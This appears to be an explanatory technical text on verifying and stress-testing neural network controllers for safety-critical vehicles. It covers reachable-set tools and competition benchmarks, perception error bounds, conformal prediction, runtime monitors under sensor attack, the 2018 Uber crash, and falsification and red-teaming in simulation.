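Suppose the shuttle's steering network corrects half of any sideways deviation at each update. If the shuttle starts within 10 cm of the lane's centre, it is within 5 cm after one update and 0.1 mm after ten. A crude tool bounds the deviation and the correction separately. It adds a deviation of up to 10 cm to a correction of up to 5 cm and gets 15 cm, even though the correction always points the other way. This bound grows by half at every update and reaches 5.8 metres after ten, so the tool can't rule out the shuttle leaving the road.

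Linear bounds avoid this by keeping the connection between the deviation and the correction. If the tool can bound the correction to within 1 cm of half the deviation, each new deviation is at most half the old one plus 1 cm, so the computed range shrinks towards 2 cm instead of growing.

The shape used to store the set also causes excess. If a tool stores every set as an axis-aligned box and the machine's motion rotates the set by 45 degrees, the new box needs sides up to 1.41 times as long. After eight such rotations, the true set is back where it started, but the box's sides can be 16 times their original length.

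Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, measured this growth on a simulated rover with a neural network controller. They computed the states from which the rover might hit an obstacle, using both their own method and an established tool, NNV. NNV's set was 1.86 times as large as theirs over half a second and 3.17 times as large over 2.5 seconds. Their method avoids this growth because it works on a grid, but the grid also makes it impractical for systems with many variables.

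Tools can also reduce the excess by splitting the starting set and analysing each piece separately. The tool CROWN-Reach used 1,024 pieces to verify a drone's controller and took almost an hour.

### What the tools can verify

Four tools attempted 12 benchmarks at ARCH-COMP 2026. In the cruise-control benchmark, a car follows another that suddenly brakes at about 2 m/s². A network with five layers of 20 neurons sets the following car's acceleration every 0.1 seconds. The following car must keep a distance of at least 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds' travel at its own speed. Each of the four tools proved that it does, taking between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds.

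The proof covers only 5 seconds, and the front car is still travelling at more than 20 m/s at the end of them. It also covers only narrow ranges of starting speeds, from 32 to 32.2 m/s for the front car and 30 to 30.2 m/s for the one behind. Covering every pair of speeds from 0 to 30 m/s in steps of this size would take 22,500 proofs. At 3.2 seconds each, they would take 20 hours of computing, which is practical if every proof succeeds. But each additional variable, such as the slope of the road or the speed of a third car, multiplies the number of proofs again.

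Other benchmarks were harder. CORA verified the 12-variable drone benchmark in 33 seconds, but JuliaReach succeeded only after shrinking each range of starting values to a hundredth of its size. No tool verified the full spacecraft-docking benchmark, in which the speed limit depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. Simulations looked stable, but Sasaki and colleagues write that CORA's reachable set "explodes over time".

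The networks in the competition are described as fairly simple, with at most a thousand neurons. They are much smaller than the networks in driving software and the largest networks that verifiers can analyse in isolation. The benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and the tools could verify mostly the same ones.

The way a network is trained can make it easier to verify. One benchmark has two networks that steer a robot around an obstacle, one trained on single states and the other on whole sets of possible states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second.

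### CLIPPER

In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues presented CLIPPER, which applies branch-and-bound to the whole loop. Earlier tools often analyse the network and the machine's motion with different methods and lose information when they pass results between the two. CLIPPER joins copies of the network and linear bounds on the motion into one graph that covers every time step, so a bound on the state at step 30 can still be written in terms of the starting state. If the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER can split the problem on a neuron or on the machine's state at an intermediate step.

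Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 instances from the 2025 ARCH-COMP benchmarks. They count 10 as solved, compared with eight for CORA, the next best tool. But four of the 12 requirements are false, and they count those instances as solved if the tool computed a reachable set. CLIPPER proved six of the eight requirements that hold. It couldn't prove the requirements for the drone or the spacecraft docking.

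CLIPPER was also much faster on some problems. It verified the cruise control in 0.5 seconds, while CORA took 60 seconds. But CORA was faster on the two robot-steering networks. CLIPPER stores its sets as boxes aligned with the coordinate axes, which grow too large when the motion rotates the sets.

These results are for a simplified model of motion that advances in fixed steps and treats the rates of change as constant within each step. This simplification can change whether a requirement holds. Three of the four requirements that are false in this model, including the pendulum's, are true in the continuous model that ARCH-COMP uses, where several tools proved them. Both results are correct for their own models, but only the continuous model is realistic enough to be a good guide to the physical machine.

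### Proofs for unlimited time

Each reachable-set proof above covers a fixed time, from one second for the pendulum to 40 seconds for the spacecraft. For longer periods, engineers can show, as in the override's proof, that one step from any state in a recoverable set always ends in that set.

In 2024, Samuel Teuber, Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer published a way to prove that neural network controllers are safe, building on the logic behind KeYmaera X. Engineers first prove, without referring to the network, that a simple rule keeps a model of the machine safe. They then use a network verifier to prove that the network's outputs always satisfy the rule. Together, the two proofs show that the network keeps that model safe for unlimited time.

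The shuttle's KeYmaera X model already provides such a rule, which says that the planner must brake fully unless the gap exceeds D(v). If a verifier proves that the network obeys this rule in every state from which the shuttle can still stop, then in the model the shuttle will never hit the obstacle, even without a monitor. The verifier only has to analyse one evaluation of the network, however long the journey is.

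D(v) contains the square of the speed, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues split nonlinear problems into pieces that linear tools can handle and deal with the remaining differences exactly. For the shuttle, engineers could instead replace the curve with straight segments, with a small loss of precision. Between 19 and 20 m/s, a segment joining the two endpoints of the curve is at most about 2 cm above it, and 20 such segments would cover every speed up to 20 m/s.

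The network must satisfy the rule in every relevant state, so a single bad output, even at a rare combination of speed and distance, makes the proof fail. Teuber and colleagues applied their method to networks that advise pilots to climb or descend. They proved some scenarios safe for unlimited time and found violations in others.

In a related VNN-COMP benchmark, a small network labels states as safe, much like the learned value functions in reachability filters. The verifier must show that every state with this label meets the safety constraint, and that the controller always moves from such a state to another one with the label. Three tools solved all 12 instances, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. For systems with up to six variables and networks with a few thousand parameters, verifiers can therefore prove that a learned safe set is correct instead of estimating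 its errors from samples.

Another benchmark concerns a drone's stability. The tools have to show that a certain quantity keeps falling as the drone moves, which implies that the drone settles down. The two best tools solved all 80 instances, 68 of them with proofs. However, the benchmark replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small network trained to imitate them, so the proofs apply to that network.

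### Replacing the camera with an image generator

All these controllers receive numbers such as speed and distance. A planner that works from camera images is harder to verify, because nobody can write an equation for the image a camera will produce at a given position. Researchers have dealt with this by replacing the camera with something they can analyse.

One replacement is a second neural network that generates images. Sydney Katz and colleagues introduced this approach in 2021 for an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a taxiway. The generator receives the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that represent everything else that affects the picture, such as the surroundings. Its image goes straight into the controller, so the two networks form a single network with only four inputs. A verifier can analyse this combined network even though the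 image in the middle has far more pixels.

VNN-COMP uses a version of this network to test whether verifiers can prove that the steering command stays within a stated distance of the output of a simpler, linear formula. α,β-CROWN proved this for 59 of the 60 instances and found a counterexample for the other. Engineers can use these proofs to analyse the loop with the linear formula and a known bound on the error, but the proofs don't show that the aircraft stays on the taxiway.

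The method assumes that the generator can produce every image that matters. A generator trained only on good-weather pictures may never produce glare or a wet surface, and two numbers are very few to represent everything that can vary. The proof doesn't cover real camera images unlike any the generator can produce.

A generator can also cause false alarms. One VNN-COMP benchmark resembles the shuttle's problem. A generator draws a road with a vehicle at a requested distance, a second network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier checks that the estimate is close to the request. α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the 21 instances, but 12 of the results were counterexamples. Some of these might come from errors in the generator. If it draws the vehicle too small, the estimate can be right for the image and still differ from the requested distance.

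### Replacing the camera with measured errors

Lin and colleagues studied a similar taxiing problem without generating images. Their aircraft moves at 5 m/s, and a network estimates its sideways position and heading from camera images. A simple formula turns these estimates into a steering command. The aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centre line.

Researchers ran the perception network on test images from a flight simulator and recorded its errors. They then chose limits that covered a given share of those errors, and assumed that the error could take the worst value within those limits at every moment. They proved that an aircraft starting on the centre line stays within its bounds for 20 seconds when the limits cover up to 99.68% of the test errors.

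With limits covering 99.7%, the proof fails for the original steering formula but succeeds for others that react differently to the two estimates. The analysis also shows that if the formula reacts too strongly to the estimated position, a wrong estimate makes the aircraft overcorrect and leave the runway. Engineers can use these results to choose a formula that tolerates the errors their cameras actually make.

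Assuming the worst-case error also reveals problems that random testing misses. In a second case study, Lin and colleagues simulated a rover 10,000 times from each starting state, with random errors in its estimated position. These simulations missed many unsafe states that the worst-case analysis found.

An error table requires less knowledge of images than a generator does, but the measured errors must be typical of those in use. The taxiing errors came from a simulator, and errors may be larger with a real camera on a wet evening. The limits also leave out the largest 0.32% of the test errors. If the camera took ten pictures a second and the errors were independent, about 47% of 20-second runs would include at least one error outside the limits. The proof wouldn't apply to those runs, though the aircraft wouldn't necessarily leave the runway.

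## Testing whether the monitor sees what it must

The override's proof also depends on perception, because it assumes that the monitor has the correct values for the shuttle's speed and its distance from the obstacle at every check. A real monitor gets these values from sensors and software, which can deliver them late or get them wrong.

Suppose the shuttle is travelling at 20 m/s in fog, and its sensors first detect the obstacle at 35 metres. The monitor orders braking at once. In the worst case, the planner is accelerating, so the shuttle covers 4.04 metres and reaches 20.4 m/s before the brakes respond. With 30.96 metres left, it hits the obstacle at √(20.4² − 2 × 6 × 30.96), or about 6.7 m/s (24 km/h). If the detection comes just after a check, braking starts another 0.1 seconds later and the impact speed rises to 8.8 m/s. The brakes, the backup and the monitor's arithmetic all work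 correctly, but the shuttle has already left the recoverable set when its sensors detect the obstacle.

If engineers know that fog limits detection to 35 metres, they can lower the speed limit to 18 m/s, where the monitor needs only 34.3 metres. But the shuttle then has to detect that it is in fog.

### Bounded errors and missed objects

Raising the monitor's threshold is enough to handle some measurement errors. Suppose the measured gap is always within 2 metres of the true one. At the old threshold of 41.5 metres, the true gap could be only 39.5 metres, and the worst case is a collision at 4.8 m/s. Raising the threshold to 43.5 metres prevents this, but when the sensor reads 2 metres short, the monitor intervenes at a true gap of 45.5 metres, 4 metres earlier than necessary. If the speed reading can also be 0.5 m/s too low, the threshold must rise by another 1.9 metres.

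The bound can also change over time. Lin and colleagues simulated a rover whose position error can grow by 0.1 metres for every second it drives with its headlights off, and returns to zero when they come on. They calculated how long the rover can safely drive without headlights from each state, so that it turns them on only when necessary.

If the detector misses an obstacle, the monitor has no gap to compare with the threshold, so raising the threshold doesn't help, even to 100 metres. Zheng and colleagues recommend that perception software report "unknown" instead of a guess when its data are missing or too uncertain. The monitor could then treat the unknown stretch of road as an obstacle. This helps if glare blinds the camera and the software detects the problem, but not if the software reports an empty road with high confidence.

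### Conformal prediction

The 2-metre bound needs evidence of its own. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for deriving such a bound from past errors, whatever the network's design and however its errors are distributed. Engineers collect n errors, sort them from smallest to largest, and take the one at position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the accepted chance of exceeding the bound and the brackets mean rounding up.

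For example, engineers could drive 999 approaches to obstacles at known distances and record the largest distance error in each. With α = 1%, k is 990. If the 990th smallest error is 2 metres, there is at least a 99% probability that the largest error in the next approach will be at most 2 metres. This is because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and 990 of those places are within the bound.

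"Equally likely" is the method's central assumption, called exchangeability. It means that the order of the 1,000 approaches carries no information about their errors. The assumption fails if engineers collect the 999 approaches in clear weather and the next one is in fog. It also fails for consecutive camera frames because their errors tend to be similar, so the example uses one error per approach.

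Even when the assumption holds, 99% is an average over all approaches. If a tenth of them are at night, the bound could hold in 99.9% of daytime approaches but only 91% of night ones.

If the override proof's other assumptions hold, a threshold of 43.5 metres would keep the shuttle from hitting a detected obstacle in at least 99% of approaches. A 99% guarantee is far too weak for a vehicle on public roads. Guaranteeing a failure chance of at most 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 recorded approaches, because with fewer the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list.

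Missed objects count as infinite errors. If the detector missed the obstacle in 20 of the 999 approaches, the 990th smallest error is infinite and there is no usable bound. If it missed only five, the bound is finite, but the error still exceeds it in approaches like those five.

### Measurements under attack

An attacker can deliberately break exchangeability by leaving the measurements alone during calibration and falsifying them later. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) worked out how many falsified measurements an override can tolerate. The paper concerns learned controllers in mobile phone networks, but its theorem is general.

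Suppose the shuttle has two distance sensors and an attacker controls one of them. The sensors read 30 and 60 metres. Either reading could be false, so the monitor can't determine the gap. With a third sensor, the readings might be 30, 60 and 60. Since at most one is false, the gap must be 60 metres.

In general, handling q corrupted sensors of this kind requires 2q + 1 sensors in total. Two explanations of the same readings can differ on as many as 2q sensors. These are the q sensors that the attacker changed and q uncorrupted ones that the monitor could wrongly flag. If the remaining sensors are always enough to distinguish between the two explanations, only one fits all the readings.

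The theorem extends this to channels that measure different things, which the monitor combines over time using a model of the system. It covers overrides that act only after the state has left a trigger set. With noiseless measurements, such an override keeps its guarantee against q corrupted channels exactly when, after any 2q channels are removed, the rest still determine the output that the safety requirement depends on, such as the gap.

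The "exactly when" also requires that the learned controller can steer the system into danger along the path hidden from the monitor. If measurements are noisy, the override still fails with too few channels, but having enough no longer makes safety certain.

A more cautious monitor can stay safe with fewer channels by intervening whenever any possible explanation of the readings implies danger. Given readings of 30 and 60 metres, it would act on the 30 and brake. But this lets the attacker stop the shuttle at will. Al-Eryani simulated both approaches on a network of six cells, where a load above 1 means overload. The load reached 52.9 when the monitor used the explanation that suited the attacker, but peaked at 0.58 when it checked every explanation. In the second case, the attacker only managed to force the backup to take over.

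Trusted sensors can greatly increase how much corruption a monitor tolerates. In the simulated network, six measurements come from phones, which an attacker can own, and others come from counters inside the base stations. With two counters, the monitor tolerated one corrupted channel. With three, it tolerated corruption of all six phone measurements, as long as the attacker couldn't corrupt the counters, because the three counters alone determined the whole state.

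Two neighbouring counters also worked better than two far apart, and Al-Eryani presents this as a reason to calculate the placement instead of relying on intuition. These results come from a small linear model, so other systems will need different numbers of trusted sensors.

The theorem covers accidental faults as well as attacks, because the corrupted values can be anything. But it depends on how many channels are corrupted, and dense fog can degrade every camera and lidar unit on the shuttle at once.

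### Miss rate, false-alarm rate and delay

Engineers describe a monitor's ordinary errors with three numbers. The miss rate is the share of dangerous situations in which the monitor doesn't intervene, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe situations in which it does. The detection delay is the time between the start of the danger and the alarm. According to Al-Eryani, Kaczmarek (2026) used these numbers to bound the probability of failure over a limited period.

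Classification accuracy is a poor measure of how many collisions a monitor prevents. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 approaches would end in a collision without the monitor. A monitor that never intervenes is right 99.9% of the time but prevents none of the collisions. One that catches nine of the ten and brakes needlessly in 100 other approaches is right only 99.0% of the time, but could prevent nine collisions. If three of those nine alarms come after the shuttle has left the recoverable set, it prevents six. A fair test therefore runs the whole shuttle through the same approaches with and without the monitor, and compares the number of collisions, their speeds and any harm from needless braking, such as a lorry hitting the shuttle from behind.

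The monitor makes 36,000 checks an hour, so a false-alarm rate of just 0.1% per check would cause 36 needless emergency stops an hour. Engineers could require two alarms in a row, which would reduce the needless stops to about one every 28 hours if errors at successive checks were independent. The real reduction would be smaller, because a cloud of steam that looks like an obstacle at one check usually still looks like one 0.1 seconds later. Requiring two alarms also delays every genuine alarm by one check, which raises the threshold from 41.5 to 44.2 metres, and it increases misses. If the detector misses an obstacle in 5% of checks, and errors are independent, it misses at least one of two in almost 10% of cases.

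### The 2018 Uber crash

On March 18, 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving unit killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

| Time before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 19.8 m/s | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
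| 5.2–2.5 s | 20 m/s | The classification switches between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle |
| 1.5 s | 19.6 m/s | The software plans to steer around an unknown object partly in its lane |
| 1.2 s | 19.3 m/s | The software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for 1 second |
| 0.2 s | 18.1 m/s | A warning sounds, and the software starts a gradual slowdown |
| 0 s | 17.4 m/s | Impact |

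The sensors detected the pedestrian, but each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't establish that she was crossing. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The car travelled about 85 metres after first detecting her before the software recognised an emergency. About 22 metres then remained, but stopping at the software's braking limit of 7 m/s² would have taken more than 26.

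Uber told the NTSB that it suppressed braking for that second because false alarms could have caused extreme manoeuvres for no reason. The human operator was supposed to take over, but the software gave no alert when the second began, and the operator was looking down, with a television show streaming on her phone. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, not just to reduce the impact speed.

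The car, a Volvo, also had its own emergency braking system. It was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritise conflicting commands. In simulations by Volvo that assumed ideal sensors, Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

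Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history when the classification changes, and to brake as hard as it is allowed to even when it can't avoid a crash. The company told investigators that the new version would have begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). By that estimate, most of the improvement comes from recognising the danger earlier, since removing the one-second delay alone could have gained at most a second.

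Waiting to confirm an alarm can be safe if engineers include the delay in the stopping distance. For the shuttle, waiting 1 second would raise the threshold from 41.5 to 70.3 metres, and the sensors would have to detect obstacles from that far away. A graded response raises the threshold less. If the monitor orders gentle braking at 2 m/s² on the first suspicion and full braking 1 second later, the threshold is about 55 metres. A false alarm then causes a slight slowdown instead of an emergency stop.

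### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Networks tend to make more mistakes on inputs unlike their training data, so engineers often add an out-of-distribution detector to flag such inputs. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested one on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The detector measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges, and rejects images with extreme values. The researchers compared it with a rule-based check that the aircraft is within its operating domain, and with a monitor that looks for unusual signals inside the network.

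The runway network was wrong on 20% of the 2,212 ordinary test images. The table shows what share of the faulty and good images each monitor rejected, calculated from the published results:

| Monitor | Test images | Faulty images rejected | Good images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-domain rules | Ordinary | 23% | 20% |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Ordinary | 20% | 19% |
| Internal signals | Ordinary | 20% | 8% |
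| All three | Ordinary | 48% | 39% |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Light fog | 37% | 41% |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Medium fog | 76% | 79% |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Dense fog | 96% | 94% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would reject equal shares of the images the network got right and those it got wrong. On ordinary images, the detector of unfamiliar inputs did barely better than random. In dense fog, it caught almost every error, but only because it rejected almost every image. It was reacting to the fog itself, even though the network still got most foggy images right.

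Dario and colleagues accept a high rejection rate for such images because they should be rare, but conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for safety-critical use. They also point out that engineers can verify rule-based checks of the operating domain. Besides predicting errors, these checks keep the system out of conditions it wasn't designed for.

A fog detector could still be useful to the shuttle if it triggered the right response. It makes sense to lower the speed limit to 18 m/s in fog even when the perception network is working adequately, but not to make an emergency stop for every foggy image.

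Inputs can also become unfamiliar gradually, for instance as a town replaces its street lighting. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes these shifts from single unusual inputs, and describes how detecting a shift can prompt engineers to retrain the network and revise its safety case.

### Monitors that are themselves learned

A monitor can learn to predict the network's mistakes directly. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained one on tens of thousands of photographs, each labelled by whether an object detector had missed a person in it. The monitor compares the detector's internal signals with a description of the same image from DINO, a general-purpose vision model, and raises an alarm if the two don't match.

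They set each monitor to a false-alarm rate of 5% on ordinary images and measured what share of people the detector found in the images that the monitor accepted:

| Monitor | Ordinary images | Rain, snow and fog |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 66.1% |
| Best result from three standard detectors of unfamiliar inputs | 65.5% | 68.3% |
| Monitor trained on failures | 84.5% | 71.4% |

The standard detectors hardly helped on ordinary images. An object detector often misses people because they are small or partly hidden, which doesn't make the image unfamiliar. The monitor trained on failures did much better, but it lost most of its advantage in bad weather, when the shuttle would need it most. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for unfamiliar kinds of image as well, but its results contradict this.

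An image counts as a failure if the detector misses anyone, even someone far away who is in no danger, so these percentages also don't measure collisions prevented. An alarm doesn't show where the missed person is. Zimmermann and colleagues have not yet measured the delay from running a second large model.

Replacing the shuttle's fixed check with a learned monitor would also mean losing part of the override's proof. Engineers can prove that a formula such as "gap below 41.5 metres" always triggers in time. For a large learned monitor, or any learned part of Waymo's validation layer, they usually have only error rates from samples.

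Engineers can keep the proof valid by letting the learned monitor add interventions but never cancel them. The fixed check still runs, and the backup takes over if either one triggers. The extra interventions add false alarms but can't invalidate the proof. If the learned monitor can overrule the fixed check to make the ride smoother, the proof no longer applies.

In this arrangement, the fixed check still misses obstacles that the perception software never reports. The shuttle relies on the learned monitor to catch those, and engineers have measured how often it fails to. That miss rate applies only to the detector whose failures the monitor was trained on, so engineers have to measure it again whenever they retrain the detector.

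## Searching for failures by simulation and red-teaming

Error rates measure how often a component fails in recorded approaches, which may not include rare combinations of conditions, such as a brief sensor fault on a slippery road at the moment the monitor should act. Engineers use falsification to look for such combinations in simulation.

### Falsification step by step

The engineer chooses which parameters the tool may vary, and over what ranges. The tool picks a value for each parameter, simulates a run and computes its robustness value, which is the margin by which the run meets the requirement. An optimiser then uses the results so far to choose new parameter values that should lower the margin. If the margin falls below zero, the engineer checks whether the failure is genuine.

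Suppose the shuttle's planner holds a steady 20 m/s and the monitor orders braking when the gap is below 41.5 metres. The tool varies three things: the deceleration the road allows (6 to 8 m/s²), the starting distance (90 to 110 metres), and when the distance sensor drops out for 0.3 seconds. During a dropout, the monitor reuses the last distance it received. The simulated shuttle can drive through the obstacle, so the robustness value is the gap when the shuttle stops, which is negative after a collision.

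| Run | Deceleration | Starting distance | Dropout begins | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 m/s² | 100.0 m | 1.0 s | +7.4 m |
| 2 | 6.2 m/s² | 100.0 m | 1.0 s | +3.7 m |
| 3 | 6.2 m/s² | 99.6 m | 1.0 s | +3.3 m |
| 4 | 6.2 m/s² | 99.6 m | 2.8 s | +1.3 m |
| 5 | 6.2 m/s² | 99.6 m | 2.9 s | −0.7 m |

In run 3, the monitor triggers braking 3 seconds into the approach, long after the dropout has ended. In run 4, the dropout coincides with that check, so braking starts 0.1 seconds and 2 metres later. In run 5, it spans two checks, and the shuttle hits the obstacle at 2.9 m/s.

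To confirm the failure, the engineer repeats the run and checks that all the values lie inside the operating domain. If the tool could choose 4 m/s², it would just find the collision on the wet road again. Next, the engineer reproduces the dropout on a closed course with a foam obstacle. The cause here is a design mistake, because the monitor reuses an old distance when the current one is missing, instead of treating it as unknown. The engineer then corrects the monitor and runs the search again.

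The optimiser gets little guidance in this example. If the dropout can begin at any of 50 checks, only three of them affect the result for a given starting distance. The other 47 give the same robustness value, so comparing them doesn't show whether to try an earlier or later dropout. Random values would still cause a collision about once in 140 runs, but random search can take far too long when failures are rarer.

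### How the tools compare

*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compared eight falsification tools on simulated cars, aircraft and other machines. Each tool had ten attempts per requirement, normally with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. The table shows results for four requirements for a car with an automatic gearbox. Each entry gives the number of successful attempts and the average number of simulations they needed.

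| Requirement | Random search | CRLFal (reinforcement learning) | GLLMPro (language model) | Ψ-TaLiRo (Bayesian optimisation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 10 (30.7) | 10 (1) | 5 (1,131.7) |
| Engine stays below 4,750 rpm for 10 seconds | 10 (18.8) | 10 (20.7) | 10 (1) | 10 (13.7) |
| After shifting into fourth gear, the car stays in it for 2.5 seconds | 10 (47.9) | 10 (23.3) | 10 (161) | 10 (37.4) |
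| If the engine stays below 3,000 rpm, speed stays below 50 for 8 seconds | 10 (472.2) | 10 (53.3) | 9 (316.7) | 6 (782.2) |

Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, show why the first requirement is hard for random search. In one run, the driver holds full throttle for about 17 seconds and then eases off. The car reaches 119.6 within the time limit, for a robustness value of +0.42. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2, for a value of −0.21. Random inputs almost never keep the throttle that high for that long. A language model given inputs named "throttle" and "brake" can propose full throttle on its first attempt, as a person would.

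This advantage disappears when the cause of the failure is less obvious. GLLMPro needed over three times as many simulations as random search on the fourth-gear requirement. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues built a similar tool that beat or tied with the best 2025 competitors on 14 of 21 requirements. But on a neural network that positions a levitating magnet, it succeeded in one attempt out of ten, while random search succeeded in all ten, averaging 39 simulations. The language model had a limit of 100 simulations per attempt to save money, so it might have done better with more.

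Khandait and colleagues declared no winner. The tools have different weaknesses, so engineers have good reason to use several and to include random search as a baseline.

### Adaptive stress testing

Minimising the robustness value tends to produce extreme failures, which may be very unlikely. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues developed it on prototypes of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X (*Adaptive Stress Testing*, 2018).

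Suppose the shuttle's sensor misses each check independently with a probability of 1%. On a road that allows 6.2 m/s², two misses at the wrong moment cause a collision. On a road that allows 6.7 m/s², it takes three. If 1% of roads are of the first kind and 20% of the second, the probabilities of these combinations are:

- 6.2 m/s² and two misses: 0.01 × 0.01² = 1 in 1,000,000
- 6.7 m/s² and three misses: 0.2 × 0.01³ = 1 in 5,000,000

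The first is five times as likely, so the engineer should probably deal with it first.

The method trains an adversary by reinforcement learning. At each step, the adversary chooses a disturbance, such as a missed reading or a turn by another aircraft, and receives the logarithm of its probability as a reward. Adding the logarithms corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so more likely sequences earn a higher total. At the end, the adversary receives a bonus if it caused a failure, or a penalty equal to its distance from one if it didn't. If the bonus is large enough, the adversary learns to cause a failure first and then to find a more likely one.

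ACAS X came as a compiled program whose internal state was hidden. Lee and colleagues therefore let the adversary choose only the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the adversary could return to a promising situation and try different continuations.

A search of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft found a near mid-air collision in 18 of them, meaning that the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Ordinary random simulation with the same computing time found none. In several cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the pilot took to respond, so advice that was right when the system gave it sent the aircraft towards each other.

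With three aircraft, 25 of 100 searches found a near collision, and some of these revealed a fault that two aircraft cannot produce. The systems coordinate in pairs to decide who climbs and who descends. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages flies level and lets the others go around it. In rare cases, all three received conflicting messages and flew level, so none moved out of the way. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it.

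Engineers can also use the method to compare two versions of a system, by rewarding the adversary when one fails and the other doesn't. Lee and colleagues did this with ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS. For each system, they searched from 2,700 starting situations for cases in which it failed and the other didn't. They found 10 for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS. A company that replaces a working controller with a safer one can therefore introduce failures the old one didn't have.

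Researchers have since applied the method to cars and ships, including autonomous electric ferries, according to *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026). *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses it on ship systems whose internal workings are hidden.

### Red-teaming a controller

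In red-teaming, people or programs act as an adversary and try to make the system fail. For a physical controller, they can target:

- **The sensors:** can glare, dropouts or false readings hide an obstacle, or make the shuttle stop for nothing?
- **The rules:** can traffic put the shuttle in a position where every action breaks a rule?
- **The switching logic:** can a sequence of events delay the handover to the backup, or make control pass back and forth?

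People are useful because they can question the engineers' assumptions. A falsifier varies only the parameters it is given. If nobody included sensor dropout, the falsifier would never find a monitor failure caused by it, but a person might ask what happens when the sensor stops reporting. A program can then search the specific cases much faster than a person could.

*Dynasto* (2026) automates the adversary in tests of driving software. It trains the behaviour of other road users by reinforcement learning and searches for starting positions with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the most promising ones. It is designed to find varied and plausible failures, because an unrestricted adversary can easily cause collisions that reveal little about the shuttle's controller. For example, it can make an oncoming car swerve into the shuttle's lane too late for any driver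 to react.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, 2026) describes simulated tests in which another road user creates a conflict that requires an urgent manoeuvre. Waymo draws the situations from human driving data, its own testing and expert knowledge, and judges its software against a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver. Engineers can use this comparison to decide which collisions the software should have avoided, but the result depends on how well the model represents a good driver.

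### Using proofs to narrow the search

A controller's switching logic can produce a huge number of paths. A program with four branches that runs ten times can take 4¹⁰, or about a million, different paths. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) uses reachable sets to avoid searching most of them.

Their tool first works out the range of commands each branch can produce. It then bounds the robustness value for a group of paths at once. As in branch and bound, it discards a group if the bounds prove it safe and splits it if they include zero. An ordinary falsifier then searches the paths that remain uncertain.

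Tsujio and colleagues tested this on a water tank and a car engine and reported that it found failures up to 98.27% faster. It was also the only tool to find the engine failures that required ten steps. An unguided falsifier reached the three-hour time limit without finding any failure that required a long sequence.

The tool proves the discarded groups safe only in its model of the machine. The model is a neural network trained on simulations, and the proof assumes a known limit on the model's error. The falsifier can also miss failures among the remaining paths, so a complete run does not prove that the controller is safe.

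### Testing the layers together and apart

Tsujio and colleagues also used the tool while correcting an engine controller. The first version had one control formula and could exceed the speed limit. The developer added a safety mode for speeds above 80 mph. This removed the original failure but created another in the transition to the safety mode. The tool found the new failure in about a minute. The developer corrected the transition, and a 17-minute search of the third version found no failures.

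Testing the safety mode alone could have missed this failure, which arose from the state in which the normal mode handed over control. Testing the shuttle's monitor and sensor separately could also miss the collision they cause together, because the monitor works when readings arrive and a 0.3-second dropout may be within the sensor's specification.

Tests of the whole shuttle may trigger the override only a few times in thousands of successful approaches, because a good planner rarely brings the shuttle near the monitor's threshold. To test the claim that the override works whatever the planner does, engineers can replace the planner with a program that always chooses the most dangerous permitted action. They also need to test the planner without the monitor, in case the planner relies on being overridden.

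### What coverage measures

Coverage measures how much of a defined space of cases the tests have exercised. Suppose engineers describe each approach with ten parameters, such as speed, slope and rain, and allow ten values for each. This gives 10 billion combinations. A million different runs would cover 0.01% of them.

Engineers therefore often aim to cover every pair of values instead. The 45 pairs of parameters have 100 value combinations each, or 4,500 in total. Each run covers 45 of these, so at least 100 runs are necessary, and a standard design covers them all in 121. This is an efficient way to find failures that depend on only two parameters.

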